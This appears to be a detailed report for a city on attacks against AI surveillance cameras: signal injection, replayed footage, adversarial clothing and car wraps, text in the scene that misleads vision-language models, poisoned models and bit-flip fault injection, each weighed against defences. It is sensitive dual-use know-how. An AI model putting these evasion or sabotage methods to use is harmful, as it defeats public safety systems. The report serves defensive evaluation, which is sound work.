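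Seven face matchers then compared frames from the same clip to test whether they would be matched as the same person. At the strictest threshold, the share of genuine pairs wrongly rejected rose from 0.66% to 100% for DINOv3, a general-purpose image model from Meta, and from 0% to 22% for VeriLook, a commercial product. It rose by only two or three percentage points for three other matchers, and the remaining two made no errors with or without the signal. Fitzsimmons and Czajka count an attack on a person as successful if that person's rejection rate rises at all. By that measure, the attack succeeded against 56% to 58% of people for the three matchers whose error rates hardly changed, so the error rates are a better guide to the attack's effect.

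The test may understate the harm to a watchlist search, because it compared disturbed frames only with one another. A watchlist search is harder because it compares a street frame with a clean photograph from another day. The strictest threshold is also based on little data. The researchers set it so that one in 1,000 pairs of different people would match, but 50 faces make only 1,225 such pairs, so one pair more or less could change the threshold.

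Fitzsimmons and Czajka recommend matchers trained with ArcFace, a method that pushes the faces of different people further apart in the model's internal representation. Both unaffected matchers used it, but so did one of the three that got slightly worse. That one has fewer than a million parameters, while the unaffected two have 25 million and 65 million, and they suspect its small size made it vulnerable. This fits the YOLO results, although neither experiment varied only model size.

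### Dark pixels as an alarm

Many image sensors have a few columns of dark pixels, which sit under an opaque cover and which the camera uses to measure its own black level. Because no light reaches them, their values should stay low and steady whatever is in view. An injected signal affects a whole row at once, including its dark pixels. In the dark-pixel study, Zhang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of these values averaged 1.5 without a signal and 40 with one. Their software flags a frame as attacked when the spread exceeds a threshold set for that model of sensor.

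On four CMOS sensors, this check had an AUC between 0.980 and 0.996. The equal error rate, the error at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common, was between 0.9% and 4.2%. The check took about a seventh of a millisecond per frame on a small hobbyist computer, so even a solar-powered camera could run it. However, most commercial sensors don't let users read the dark pixels, and the researchers imitated them by covering part of the ordinary sensor. Manufacturers would have to build the check into their sensors or let users read the dark pixels. One leading manufacturer reportedly confirmed that this was feasible.

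They also argue that no attacker could stay hidden for long. With a miss rate of 2.7% per frame, they calculate the chance of missing 30 frames in a row as 0.027³⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷. This calculation wrongly assumes that the misses are independent, as the first estimate for Ellery's five cameras did. A signal missed in one frame will probably be missed in the next, because the transmitter, the distance and the sensor are still the same. At 30 frames a second, a false alarm rate of 2.7% would also flag a normal frame on each camera nearly once a second, so a working system would have to wait for several flagged frames in a short period before raising an alarm.

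Their more persuasive argument is that a signal too weak to affect the dark pixels is also too weak to matter. At low power, the dark pixels reacted even when the stripes were barely noticeable. At 20 cm, neither the picture nor the dark pixels changed measurably.

Köhler and colleagues proposed a way to detect injected signals without dark pixels. At random moments, the camera takes one frame with the shortest possible exposure. This frame should be almost black, so any brightness in it suggests an injected signal. Each check uses up a frame of video, and on a sunny street even the shortest exposure may let in enough light to cause a false alarm.

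### Why compatibility tests don't cover attacks

Manufacturers already test electronic products for electromagnetic compatibility, the ability of devices to work near one another without disrupting each other. A camera that passes should keep working beside a tram line or a phone mast. Zhang and colleagues argue in the dark-pixel study that passing is not enough against a deliberate attack, because earlier experiments had disturbed equipment that met the standards and had the usual shielding, filtering and grounding. The standards deal with accidental interference, whereas an attacker can search for the frequency that affects a particular cable most and bring the transmitter closer than any ordinary appliance would be. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add in *SoK*, a review of published attacks on sensors, that the tests cover only certain frequency ranges.

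More shielding helps up to a point. Köhler and colleagues note that a camera needs an opening for light, that a fine metal mesh over the opening degrades the picture, and that shielding traps heat, which adds noise. Adding shielding to cameras already in service would be expensive, and the signal from a stronger transmitter could still get through.

### Distance, aim and power on a real street

A camera on a pole is usually several metres up, and none of these transmitters worked from more than half a metre away. In the dark-pixel study, Zhang and colleagues give the usual rule that doubling the range of a radio transmitter in open space takes about four times the power. By that rule, moving a transmitter from 5 cm to 5 m raises the power needed 10,000-fold, from 3 watts to 30 kilowatts. The rule is only approximate so close to an antenna, and a directional antenna would reduce the power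 needed. Zhang and colleagues also cite an attack on electric-vehicle charging that worked from 10 m, so the short distances in the laboratory partly reflect modest equipment and legal limits on transmission.

Xiao and colleagues say that attacks using radio energy generally have a short range and need expensive, bulky equipment, and that the attacker has to find the target's sensitive frequencies in advance. Using more power also endangers the attacker. For their own small coil, Fitzsimmons and Czajka calculate that people should stay at least half a metre away during prolonged use.

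An attacker close enough to hold a coil against a camera could also just cover it, but the coil leaves no trace, and an operator would probably mistake the coloured bands for a fault. The attack is most plausible against cameras within arm's reach, such as those on Ellery's 40 patrol cars or at a school entrance. Radio energy needs no line of sight, so the transmitter could be out of the camera's view.

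Lasers work from much further away. According to Xiao and colleagues, cheap hand-held devices have blinded optical sensors from more than 10 m, although keeping the beam on a small target at that range often requires a fixed mount. A pole camera is an easier target than one on a moving car because it stays still. Line of sight is rarely a problem, since any spot in the camera's view has a clear path to its lens. But the attack is easy to notice, because a sudden glare over the whole picture can set off a simple over-exposure alarm.

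The Axis dome is the only finished surveillance camera in these experiments, and it withstood 0.1 watts at 3 cm. The 2025 and 2026 experiments used several watts but tested only camera modules and a phone, so it is still unknown how a street camera in its housing would respond to that much power.

### Replaying old footage

An attacker who controls the route the video travels can record a quiet hour and replay it to the operators while something else happens in the street. *SurFi* (Lakshmanan, Bang and colleagues, 2019) cites two public demonstrations. In 2013, researchers used a flaw in a camera's web page to replace the live picture with a still image of an empty scene. In 2015, another group took over the network cable between a camera and the surveillance system without breaking the connection. Replayed footage is hard to detect from the video alone, because an empty corridor looks the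 same from one hour to the next.

SurFi checks for replayed video by comparing the footage with the Wi-Fi signals in the room. A moving body changes how radio waves reflect between a Wi-Fi transmitter and receiver, and ordinary equipment can record those changes. The software uses the Wi-Fi signal to detect the start of a movement, since the video may be false. It then calculates the movement's start time, end time and repetition rate, once from the Wi-Fi signal and once from the positions of 25 points on the body in the video. Each of the three values earns a point if the two sources agree closely enough, for example within 2.5 seconds for the start time. A low average score over several movements suggests that the video is a replay.

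The researchers tested the system in an office of 4.9 by 2.6 metres with four people, who repeatedly raised an arm, thumped a table or clapped. Live video scored between 2.5 and 2.8 points out of 3 on average, and replayed video about 0.8. The system caught up to 98.8% of replays with 0.1% false positives. But the mismatch was easy to find because each movement had its own fixed rhythm, unlike a burglar's less regular movements, and each replay showed a different movement from the one in the room.

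SurFi's design also assumes an indoor space entirely within the camera's view. At a junction in Ellery, buses behind the camera and several pedestrians at once would affect the Wi-Fi signal. The general idea of checking video against a second sensor transfers better than the system itself. Many roads have buried sensors that count vehicles, and a feed that shows an empty road while the sensors record forty cars is worth checking.

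### Signing video at the camera

Digitally signed video guards against replay and editing without a second sensor. The camera holds a secret key, ideally in a protected chip. For each short run of frames, it computes a hash, a short number that changes if any part of the video changes. It combines this hash with the time, its own identity and the hash of the previous run, then signs the result with the secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. The check fails if somebody edits a frame, and if somebody cuts out a run, the previous hash stored with the next run no longer matches the run before it.

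Replayed footage is harder to catch because its original signature is still valid. To detect it, the server has to compare the signed time with its own clock. It can also send the camera a new random number to include in the next signature, which an old recording could not contain. Encrypting the connection gives less protection than signing the video, because it protects against people who tap the cable but not against changes made after the video reaches the recorder.

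A signature protects video only after the camera signs it. If somebody covers the lens, the camera still signs the obscured video. It also signs frames with coloured stripes, because the signal changes the pixel values before the camera computes the hash. An intruder who controls the firmware, as in the 2013 demonstration, might make the camera sign false frames. If all 200 cameras shared a key, an attacker who stole it from one patrol car could forge video from any of them.

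Lakshmanan and colleagues wrote in 2019 that many cameras in service had no end-to-end protection of the video's integrity, and that replacing them would be too expensive. Xiao and colleagues describe research on building the protection into the sensor, using tiny manufacturing differences between its light-sensitive transistors to encrypt the image and verify its origin. This would leave an attacker less wiring to interfere with, but it would not help with a covered lens.

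Before relying on signed video, Ellery would need to ask its vendor whether each camera has its own key, whether the server checks the time as well as the signature, and what operators see when a check fails. Lost data and faulty updates will also make checks fail, and operators who see these warnings every night will learn to ignore them.

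## Patterns that hide people and vehicles from the detector

Signing video does not protect against adversarial patterns, which are printed or worn designs that make a detector miss or mislabel what they cover. The camera works normally and the picture is accurate. An operator watching the feed would see a person in an oddly patterned shirt, but the detector scores that person below the confidence threshold, so the operator gets no alert to check that feed.

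### How a computer finds a pattern

Researchers find these patterns by repeated adjustment. A program pastes a patch of random colours onto pictures of people, runs a detector, and changes the colours slightly in whatever direction lowers the detector's score. It then repeats this until the score stops falling. In symbols, the program looks for

p* = arg minₚ E[ c(x ⊕ t(p)) ].

Here p is a candidate pattern and x is a picture of a person. The function t makes a random change to the pattern, such as tilting, shrinking or dimming it, and ⊕ means pasting the result onto the person. c is the detector's confidence that a person is present, and E is the average over many pictures and random changes. "arg minₚ" means "the p that makes this average smallest", and p* is that pattern.

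A pattern can still work after printing because the program optimises its average score over many pictures and random changes. With one picture and no random changes, the program would find colours that depend on the exact value of each pixel. Printers shift those values, folds in cloth distort the pattern, and cameras blur it. Distance does more damage, because a print covers a hundredth as many pixels at 15 metres as at 1.5 metres. To score well on average, a pattern has to rely on features coarse enough to remain after all of this. It may therefore be weaker under any one condition than a pattern made for that condition alone.

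The program normally needs the model's weights to work out which way to change the colours. An attacker who lacks them can optimise the pattern against a substitute model, or against the real one taken from a captured camera.

### Trials at arm's length

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a patch that works on detectors it was not made for. Most earlier patches lowered only the confidence score. Their patch also pushes the detector's boxes off the person and interferes with the step that discards overlapping boxes, so that one part of the detector can't make up for an error in another.

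They then printed the patch, and volunteers wore it at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from a camera, facing it or turned 30 degrees to either side. It worked better at 1 and 1.5 metres than at 0.5, and better when the wearer faced the camera than when they were turned. The researchers describe 1.5 metres as typical of long-range surveillance, but nobody on the pavement can get that close to a camera five metres up a pole. The trials therefore have little bearing on Ellery's 160 pole cameras and are more relevant to a body camera or a camera at a school entrance.

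The trials were also small, with 20 attempts at each combination of distance and angle. If a patch succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 56% to 94%, so differences between neighbouring settings could easily be due to chance.

### A pattern made for high cameras

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on pole-mounted cameras in *AdvSerial*. They trained a clothing pattern on three kinds of images at once: ordinary photographs with a flat patch pasted on, computer-generated figures wearing the pattern in random poses and from random viewpoints, and short sequences of consecutive frames showing such a figure in motion. For the sequences, the training penalty is larger when a detection interrupts a long run of misses, which favours patterns that hide the wearer steadily over ones that do so intermittently.

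The attackers had full access to the detector, YOLOv5n, the smallest of its family. The physical trials used a Hikvision surveillance camera, mounted at three metres indoors and five metres outdoors, to film people in printed clothes. Outdoor filming distances ranged from 5 to 30 metres. A miss meant the detector gave the person a confidence of 0.5 or less, put the box in the wrong place or named the wrong kind of object.

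The detector's mean confidence was 84.30% on 525 pictures of people in ordinary clothes and 39.38% on 525 pictures of people wearing the pattern. Confidence fell below the threshold in 392 of the pictures with the pattern, an attack success rate of about 75%. The paper's higher success rate of 89.71% comes from a simulation against YOLOv2, a detector from 2017. In the same simulation, plain white, grey and random patches caused misses in 13% to 17% of pictures, so most of the effect came from optimising the pattern.

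The pattern's effect depended heavily on how the wearer moved. The detector found people in ordinary clothes in every frame, whatever they were doing. It found people wearing the pattern in 8% of frames when they were sneaking, 9% when standing, 16% when running and 36% when walking. Huang and colleagues attribute this to limbs covering parts of the pattern and exposing parts of the body. Most people in front of a street camera are walking, so a miss rate of about 64% is a better guide for Ellery than the headline 75%.

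Success also depended on the viewing angle. The pattern made for YOLOv5 succeeded more than 80% of the time from the front and sides, but less often from some rear angles. The patterns made for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 almost never worked from a few rear angles. The simulation had predicted at least 95% success from behind.

The simulations also gave conflicting results. In one, the pattern hid its wearer almost every time until the camera looked down at more than 60 degrees, and still succeeded about 57% of the time at the steepest angles. In another, with the camera at 60 degrees in sunshine, no version of the pattern succeeded more than 46% of the time. Huang and colleagues advise operators to mount cameras at more than 45 degrees, but their first simulation suggests that this helps only when a camera points almost straight down, and a camera at that angle would capture few faces or number plates.

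The second simulation shows why success rates need a baseline. At night, the detector missed 31% of people wearing no pattern and 67% of people wearing the one made for YOLOv5. In sunshine, it missed 6% and 35%. The pattern raised the miss rate by 29 percentage points in sunshine and 36 at night, and darkness accounted for much of the 67%.

#### Against other detectors

An attacker who doesn't know Ellery's model needs a pattern that transfers, meaning it also works on models it wasn't trained on. Huang and colleagues trained one on YOLOv2, a very old detector, and tested it in simulation against newer models. YOLOv8n found 64% of the people, YOLOv10n 67%, and YOLOv12n, from 2025, 92%. Against seven older patterns, detection rates were mostly above 90% for all three models. Their pattern therefore transferred to some extent, but it barely affected the newest detector tested.

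The paper's two results for Faster R-CNN are hard to reconcile. In a comparison of attack methods, the pattern trained on YOLOv2 hid 79% of people from this detector. In a separate test of transfer, patterns trained on YOLO models hid between 4% and 30% of people. A city therefore could not be sure that choosing Faster R-CNN would give it any resistance to these patterns.

### Clothing that hides people from thermal cameras

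Thermal cameras record heat, so ink has little effect on them. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) put pieces of insulating material inside a coat, where they block body heat and appear as dark shapes in thermal images. They optimised the placement of the pieces using three-dimensional models built from real thermal photographs. The coat looks ordinary in visible light.

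Eight volunteers turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from a thermal camera, and the researchers ran the pictures through a version of YOLOv9 trained on thermal street scenes.

| Clothing | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coat | 7% | 8% |
| Coat with insulation in random places | 27% | 23% |
| Coat with insulation in optimised places | 80% | 77% |

The middle row is a useful control that many studies of patterns lack. Insulation in no particular arrangement hid people about a quarter of the time, and optimising its position added more than 50 percentage points. The coat works less well in weather above about 30 degrees Celsius, because the insulation gets close to body temperature and the shapes fade.

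These success rates can't be compared directly with Huang and colleagues' 75%, because Zhu and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.7 instead of 0.5. They tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that the coat succeeded more often as the threshold rose. A pattern only has to push the detector's confidence score below the threshold, which is easier when the threshold is higher. A city that raises its threshold to reduce false alarms therefore also makes such a coat more likely to work.

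### Why frame counts mislead

Zhu and colleagues took their 6,000 pictures from 100 videos, about 60 per video, a third of a second apart. Neighbouring pictures show the same volunteer in the same coat against the same background, so the 6,000 pictures contain much less information than 6,000 separate encounters would.

The same problem affects what a success rate means for a camera in the street. Suppose a pattern makes the detector miss its wearer in 75% of frames, and the wearer is in view for ten frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten frames miss is

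0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056,

or about 6%, and the camera finds the wearer 94 times in 100. If the misses are fully linked, so that a pattern which works in one frame works in all of them, the chance is 75%. Both cases fit the reported success rate exactly. So would a mixture: if half of all wearers were completely hidden and the detector found the other half in every second frame, the average miss rate would still be 75%, and about half of the wearers would pass unseen.

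Printed clothes probably fall between the two extremes. Frames a twenty-fifth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a miss in one makes a miss in the next very likely. Over several seconds the wearer turns, swings an arm and moves closer, and Huang and colleagues' results show that all of these change the odds of detection. A camera therefore gets several fairly separate chances to detect someone on a long walk across a junction, but almost none to detect a gun that is in view for two frames.

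One good frame may not be enough to raise an alert, either, because many systems wait until they have detected an object in several frames, which removes a lot of false alarms. If Ellery's software required three detections in ten frames, the wearer in the independent case would escape 53% of the time instead of 6%, and the rule would account for most of those escapes.

#### Effects on tracking

Huang and colleagues ran four trackers on video of people in ordinary clothes and in the pattern. The failure rates below are the paper's attack success rates for tracking. The gap is the longest run of frames in which the tracker lost the person.

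| Tracker | How it follows a person | Failures, ordinary clothes | Failures, pattern | Longest gap, in frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | Links detections, including weak ones | 8% | 89% | 8, rising to 47 |
| DeepSORT | Links detections by position and appearance | 8% | 57% | 10, rising to 74 |
| QDTrack | Compares many regions across frames | 15% | 29% | 13, unchanged |
| SiamRPN++ | Searches for a match to a starting image of the person | 5% | 6% | 6, rising to 8 |

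The two trackers that depend most on the detector performed worst. At 25 frames a second, the camera's rate in the physical trials, a gap of 74 frames lasts about three seconds, long enough for DeepSORT to treat the person as somebody new when they reappear. SiamRPN++ was hardly affected because it doesn't use the detector while it tracks, but it needs the person's starting location, which in an automatic system usually comes from the detector.

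In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, a review published in April, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue that researchers should judge attacks on surveillance by their effect on whole tracks. An operator needs the system to keep the right path attached to the right person over time. Judged this way, an attack can look weaker or stronger than the number of frames in which it hides someone would suggest. A shirt that hides its wearer in most frames achieves little if the tracker picks the person up again in the others. A pattern that never hides anybody, but makes the tracker swap two people's identities as they pass, could send an officer after the wrong person.

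The review reports no new experiments, but arithmetic supports its argument. Two patterns that each hide a person in 75% of frames can differ more than tenfold in how often they get that person past a camera undetected, and only a test that scores the whole walk past the camera can show the difference. For plate readers, the equivalent measure is whether the system recorded the car at all.

### The wrapped Toyota

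The best-known demonstration on a police-style camera used a car covered in a pattern from a project called noRecognition. The security professional Bill Swearingen presented the pattern in August 2026 at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that Swearingen and Donut Media, a car channel, had put it on a 2009 Toyota Yaris and driven the car past a Flock Safety camera. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told TechCrunch.

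Swearingen also reported about 31 million tests. According to Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), these were digital tests in which a program generated a pattern, tried it against detection software, and used the result to generate a better one. The number measures how long the search ran, not how often a printed pattern works on a road.

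Swearingen says the project has found a pattern to beat each of the 11 open-source detectors it tried, but told Fast Company that the search for a single pattern that works on many models was still going on. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* reported that in August the public physical evidence was one test on one Flock camera, with no raw logs or independent audit. One success is weak evidence of reliability, since a wrap that works one time in twenty could also have succeeded in that test.

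Donut Media's own account, which followed in early September, was less flattering. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* reports that without a wrap, the camera detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. With the body wrapped, it still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. Carscoops called the result impractical and noted that people would easily spot the car. It isn't clear whether this was a separate trial or a full account of the one Swearingen announced.

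Swearingen told the team that the camera takes and saves a photo only if it detects a car with at least 75% confidence. That may be only partly right. The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026), summarising an investigation by Wired and 404 Media, reports that the camera takes roughly 28 to 100 photos, at different exposures, when something moves into view. Both accounts could be true if motion triggers the photos and the camera keeps only those that meet the 75% threshold. In that case, the vendor could weaken the attack by changing one setting.

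Having 28 photos of a car also makes it harder to hide. If a wrap fooled the detector in 75% of photos, and each result were independent, the chance of escaping detection in all 28 would be about one in 3,000. The results would not be independent, because the car passes at much the same angle in every photo, but a wrap that works as intermittently as the one in the video would probably fail.

### Words in the scene

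Some newer camera systems use a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together, to describe scenes or find footage that matches a typed search. These models can read text in an image, so an attacker can mislead them with written words, without optimising a pattern. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and the company's CLIP model identified the apple as an iPod.

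An ordinary detector recognizes people and cars by their shape and doesn't read the words on a T-shirt, but a vision-language model processes text along with the rest of the image, so a sign in view can change its description of everything else. The risk is greater if the model also follows written instructions, because it may not distinguish the operator's instructions from lettering in the street. A passer-by could attempt this attack without knowing the model's weights, although the lettering has to be large enough for the camera to resolve, and the operators can read it too.

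The safest design limits the decisions that depend on the model. If Ellery used it only to search stored footage, a misleading sign could hide a clip from a search, which could harm an investigation but wouldn't affect live alerts. If the model also ranked alerts or wrote the summary that an officer reads before stopping somebody, the same sign could affect what officers do in the street. Ellery could test its system by putting harmless signs in front of a spare camera and comparing the model's descriptions with and without them.

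### Defences, and attackers who know about them

A defence that stops existing patterns may fail against someone who designs a new pattern to get round it. A useful test therefore includes a further attack by someone who knows how the defence works, but few published tests do this. Dela Cruz and colleagues call defences for surveillance fragmented and note that a defence that works against a particular kind of pattern or sensor often fails with another camera, distance or sensor.

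A second network can search each picture for adversarial patterns and raise an alert when it finds one. Huang and colleagues tested one such network, NAPGuard, on 525 real photographs for each pattern. It flagged 378 photographs of one earlier pattern, 352 of another, and 1 of their own pattern.

The researchers knew that NAPGuard picks up the sharp seams where copies of a pattern meet, so they designed theirs to hide the seams. This cut the detection rate from about 70% to 0.2%. They did not test whether NAPGuard could detect the new pattern after being retrained on it, so the result shows only that this version of the defence is easy to avoid. NAPGuard also flagged none of the pictures of one other pattern and only five of another, both made to look more natural.

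Vendors can use adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled pictures of people wearing known patterns to the training data so that the detector learns to find them. Swearingen appears to expect this to work against any pattern that vendors can copy. According to Fast Company, noRecognition keeps its strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train on them, and generates a different pattern for each garment it sells.

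After retraining, an attacker can repeat the search described by the formula against the new model. A vendor that reports success against the old patterns has therefore completed only the first stage of the test. Ellery needs the success rate of patterns made against the retrained model, along with any loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Lowering the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would recover many of the people wearing the AdvSerial pattern, whose scores averaged 0.39, but it would also cause more false alarms. The city could use the lower threshold only where the extra alerts are worth checking, such as at a school gate at night. An attacker could respond by optimising the pattern for a lower score, though that would probably be harder.

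**Motion and time.** Patterns can also hide objects from software that combines several frames, even though it should be able to recover from a few misses. Huang and colleagues tested Sparse4D-v3, a detector for self-driving cars that combines several cameras and uses earlier frames. The share of objects it missed in their test was 36% without any pattern, 66% with their pattern and 65% with an adversarial T-shirt design from 2020. They credit their pattern's steadiness over time for its effect, but the T-shirt design had no such feature. Nobody had optimised either pattern against Sparse4D-v3, so an attacker who did might do better.

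Software can pick up the movement of a person hidden by a pattern without having to recognise what is moving. It can compare each frame with the background and find that something the size of a person has crossed the road while the detector reported nobody. Rain, shadows and swaying branches also move, so these mismatches would make poor alerts, but operators could log them to see if one camera was suddenly missing far more than usual. The buried vehicle sensors that could expose replayed video would also count a car wrapped in a pattern.

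A coat designed to fool thermal cameras looks normal to an ordinary camera, and a shirt printed to fool ordinary cameras is not designed to affect a thermal one. A pole with both cameras would detect a person wearing either garment, provided it raised an alert when either camera found a person. If it required both cameras to agree, fooling one would be enough to evade it. Alerting on either camera produces more false alarms than requiring both.

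Attackers have already begun to target visible and thermal detectors together. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe patches that evade both, and clothing whose pattern appears only when the wearer heats it. This clothing makes observation an unreliable test, because a system can appear to work for months, then fail when someone turns the pattern on. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between the sensors as a warning, which would catch a pattern that fools only one of them.

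Huang and colleagues recommend overlapping cameras that see the same place from different directions. They did not test this, but their results support it, because their patterns worked much less well from some angles behind the wearer. If camera 117 sees a wearer's chest while the camera across the junction sees the same person's back, the pattern has to work from both sides at once. Identical cameras help here, although they do not help when the model can't recognise a type of vehicle.

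## Stealing, altering and corrupting the on-board model

Besides changing the scene with a printed pattern, an attacker can target the detector itself, by copying it off the camera or changing the numbers inside it. Researchers have studied both, mostly on development boards, phones and desktop computers, and in simulation. Their results are a good guide to how a model on a chip fails, but they are less useful for judging how easily someone could make it fail on a camera five metres up a pole.

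### Where the model sits

A trained model is a file that lists the network's layers and its weights, the numbers set during training. The file contains no ordinary program code, as Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) explain in *Breaking SafetyCore*. A separate program, the inference engine, reads the file and does the arithmetic. Most companies use one of a few engines, most of them open source, because tuning an engine for every type of chip is expensive.

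The camera keeps the model file in permanent storage. At startup, it copies the model into working memory, and from there the weights pass in pieces to the accelerator, the hardware that does most of the multiplying. While camera 117 is running, its weights may therefore be in all three places.

An attacker who can add pictures to the training data can poison the model during training. One who controls the update channel can send the cameras a malicious update. A login or physical access to one camera may be enough to replace the stored model file, perhaps with a model that works normally except that it ignores white vans. An attacker can also change bits in working memory or in the accelerator. This leaves the stored file correct, so an inspector who checks only the file will find nothing wrong.

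Poisoned training data or a malicious update affects all 200 of Ellery's cameras, while a replaced file or a few changed bits normally affects one.

### One changed bit

Small devices often store each weight as an eight-bit whole number from −128 to 127 and multiply it by a fixed scale to get the real value. This is called quantisation. For example, a weight with a stored number of 20 and a scale of 0.01 has a real value of 0.20. In binary, 20 is 00010100. The lowest bit is worth 1, the next 2, then 4, and so on up to 64, and the top bit is worth −128.

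| Bit that changes | Stored number | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.20 |
| Lowest | 21 | 0.21 |
| Top | −108 | −1.08 |

Suppose the weight multiplies an input of 5, and the neuron's other inputs add up to 2. The total is 3.0 with the correct weight, 3.05 if the lowest bit changes and −3.4 if the top bit changes, because the top bit moves the weight 128 times as far as the lowest one does. Many networks replace negative totals with zero, so the neuron would output 0 instead of 3.0.

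Storing a weight in eight bits also limits the damage, because no change can take the stored number outside the range from −128 to 127. By contrast, a 32-bit floating-point weight stores its order of magnitude in a separate group of bits, and an error there can turn 0.2 into a 38-digit number that overwhelms every other input.

### Three experiments on real hardware

Deliberately causing such errors is called fault injection. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, wrote four image classifiers, 4 megabytes at a time, into a memory chip on a test board. They hit the chip with one electromagnetic pulse from a small coil, read back the corrupted weights and ran the classifiers with them on a separate graphics card.

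Three months later, in May, the same team attacked a complete accelerator, an Intel USB stick that developers use to run vision models on small computers. For *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Kučerák, Breier and Hou, 2026), they removed the stick's casing, held the coil within about half a millimetre of the chip and fired one pulse just before or during the classification of 512 pictures.

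In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, published in November 2026, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues used Rowhammer to change bits in the target model. Their program ran without administrator rights on the same desktop computer as the model. The attack required knowledge of the network's structure but not its weights.

| Experiment | Hardware | Network and task | Bits changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
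|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breier and colleagues | Memory chip on a test board | ResNet-50, 1,000 kinds of object | About 2.5 million | 75% | 0.15% to 49%, depending on the part of the network |
| Kučerák and colleagues | USB accelerator | ResNet-50, 1,000 kinds of object | Unknown | 78% | 2% to 3%, after about three pulses in ten |
| Abumandour and colleagues | Desktop computer | ResNet-50, ten kinds of object | About 10 | 96% | 22% |
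| Abumandour and colleagues | Desktop computer | MobileNetV1, person or no person | About 4 | 85% | 53% |

Guessing would score 0.1% on the first two rows, about 10% on the third and 50% on the last. On the last task, which is the closest to a street camera's, changing about four bits left the network little better than guessing.

In the February experiment, the pulse changed 6% to 7.5% of the bits, whatever the number format. Floating-point models fell to about the level of guessing almost wherever the pulse landed. The 8-bit models did better. The paper's summary reports that VGG-11, a very large network, kept an accuracy of around 70%, but this was true only when the pulse hit its middle section. When the pulse hit the first block of weights, accuracy fell to 0.15%. The middle section is mostly one layer of about 100 million weights, and a pulse changed roughly 0.6% of them. The smallest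 detectors have only a few million weights in total, so a detector on a pole camera might fit inside a single 4-megabyte block and would have far less redundancy.

On the Intel stick, 18% to 31% of pulses at the most sensitive spot caused a collapse, depending on the network and the timing. Accuracy then stayed below 5% until the researchers reloaded the model, and the stick reported every wrong result as a success. Another 12% to 40% of pulses made the stick stop responding, which is much easier to notice. Kučerák and colleagues recorded 22 collapses in full, and in 12 of them the network gave the same answer for every picture. A street camera with the same fault might report a car in every frame, or report nothing. Ellery's operators would notice the constant cars within minutes, but could easily mistake a lack of reports for a quiet night.

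These rates apply to spots the researchers had searched for. When they sent pulses to 2,750 random positions before the stick began classifying, only three caused a collapse. They tested one stick and did not run a matching set of trials without pulses. An attacker would also have to open camera 117's housing, and anyone who has done that could take the camera instead. Unlike theft, a pulse leaves the camera appearing healthy, and restarting it removes the evidence.

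### Why a few changed bits are enough

Networks quantised to eight bits still store a few values at 32 bits, mainly biases, which are constants added to a neuron's total. In an image network, each bias applies across the whole picture, so an error in one of its higher bits can push an entire channel to its limit for every picture.

Eight-bit weights make up between 90.3% and 99.8% of the stored bits in the six image networks that Abumandour and colleagues tested, so a random error nearly always lands where it does little harm. In simulation, 64 random bit changes barely affected the typical accuracy of five of the six. When the researchers limited the random changes to 32-bit values, the typical successful attack needed 24 or fewer to reduce a network to guessing, in all ten networks studied, including four language models. Earlier work had treated 8-bit storage as a protection against changed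 bits, but these results suggest that it protects much less well against deliberate changes than against random errors.

An attacker would need to run a program on a camera to use Rowhammer against it. If every program on the camera has full privileges, the attacker could replace the model file instead. Rowhammer is more useful on devices that isolate programs from each other, or on a server that analyses video for several customers. It fails if the accelerator holds the 32-bit values in its own memory, which Rowhammer can't reach. The researchers tested the attack on a desktop computer, not a camera.

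### Accidental errors

Bits can also change without an attacker. *AFarePart* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2025) lists causes including ageing hardware, reduced supply voltage and radiation. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on repairing corrupted weights, uses one error model for all causes, in which every bit is equally likely to change. This is reasonable for a single weight, because if the stored number changes from 20 to −108, the neuron stops activating whether the cause was radiation or an attacker's coil.

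Accidental errors change bits more or less at random, while an attacker can choose which bits to change. Rahaman and colleagues simulated an attacker who picked the 500 most damaging bits in ResNet-18, and accuracy on a ten-class task fell from about 95% to 10%, no better than guessing. A camera could therefore withstand years of accidental errors and still fail after an attacker changes a few hundred chosen bits, or only ten if they are in the model's biases.

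*SPINE* (Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues, 2026) complicates the worked example. The researchers ran three tiny networks, with between 840 and 3,744 weights, on a microcontroller board and let random bit errors build up until the networks misclassified satellite pictures. The first layers were the most fragile, as in the February experiment, but errors in the low-order bits caused most of the wrong answers. Changing the top bit of an 8-bit weight rarely caused a wrong answer because it usually crashed the program, for reasons the researchers don't explain.

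This doesn't contradict the arithmetic, since they counted which bits were involved in a wrong answer and did not measure how far each weight moved. But protecting only the top three to five bits of the weights in sensitive layers, as Rahaman and colleagues do, would have left many of the wrong answers on the microcontroller board uncorrected.

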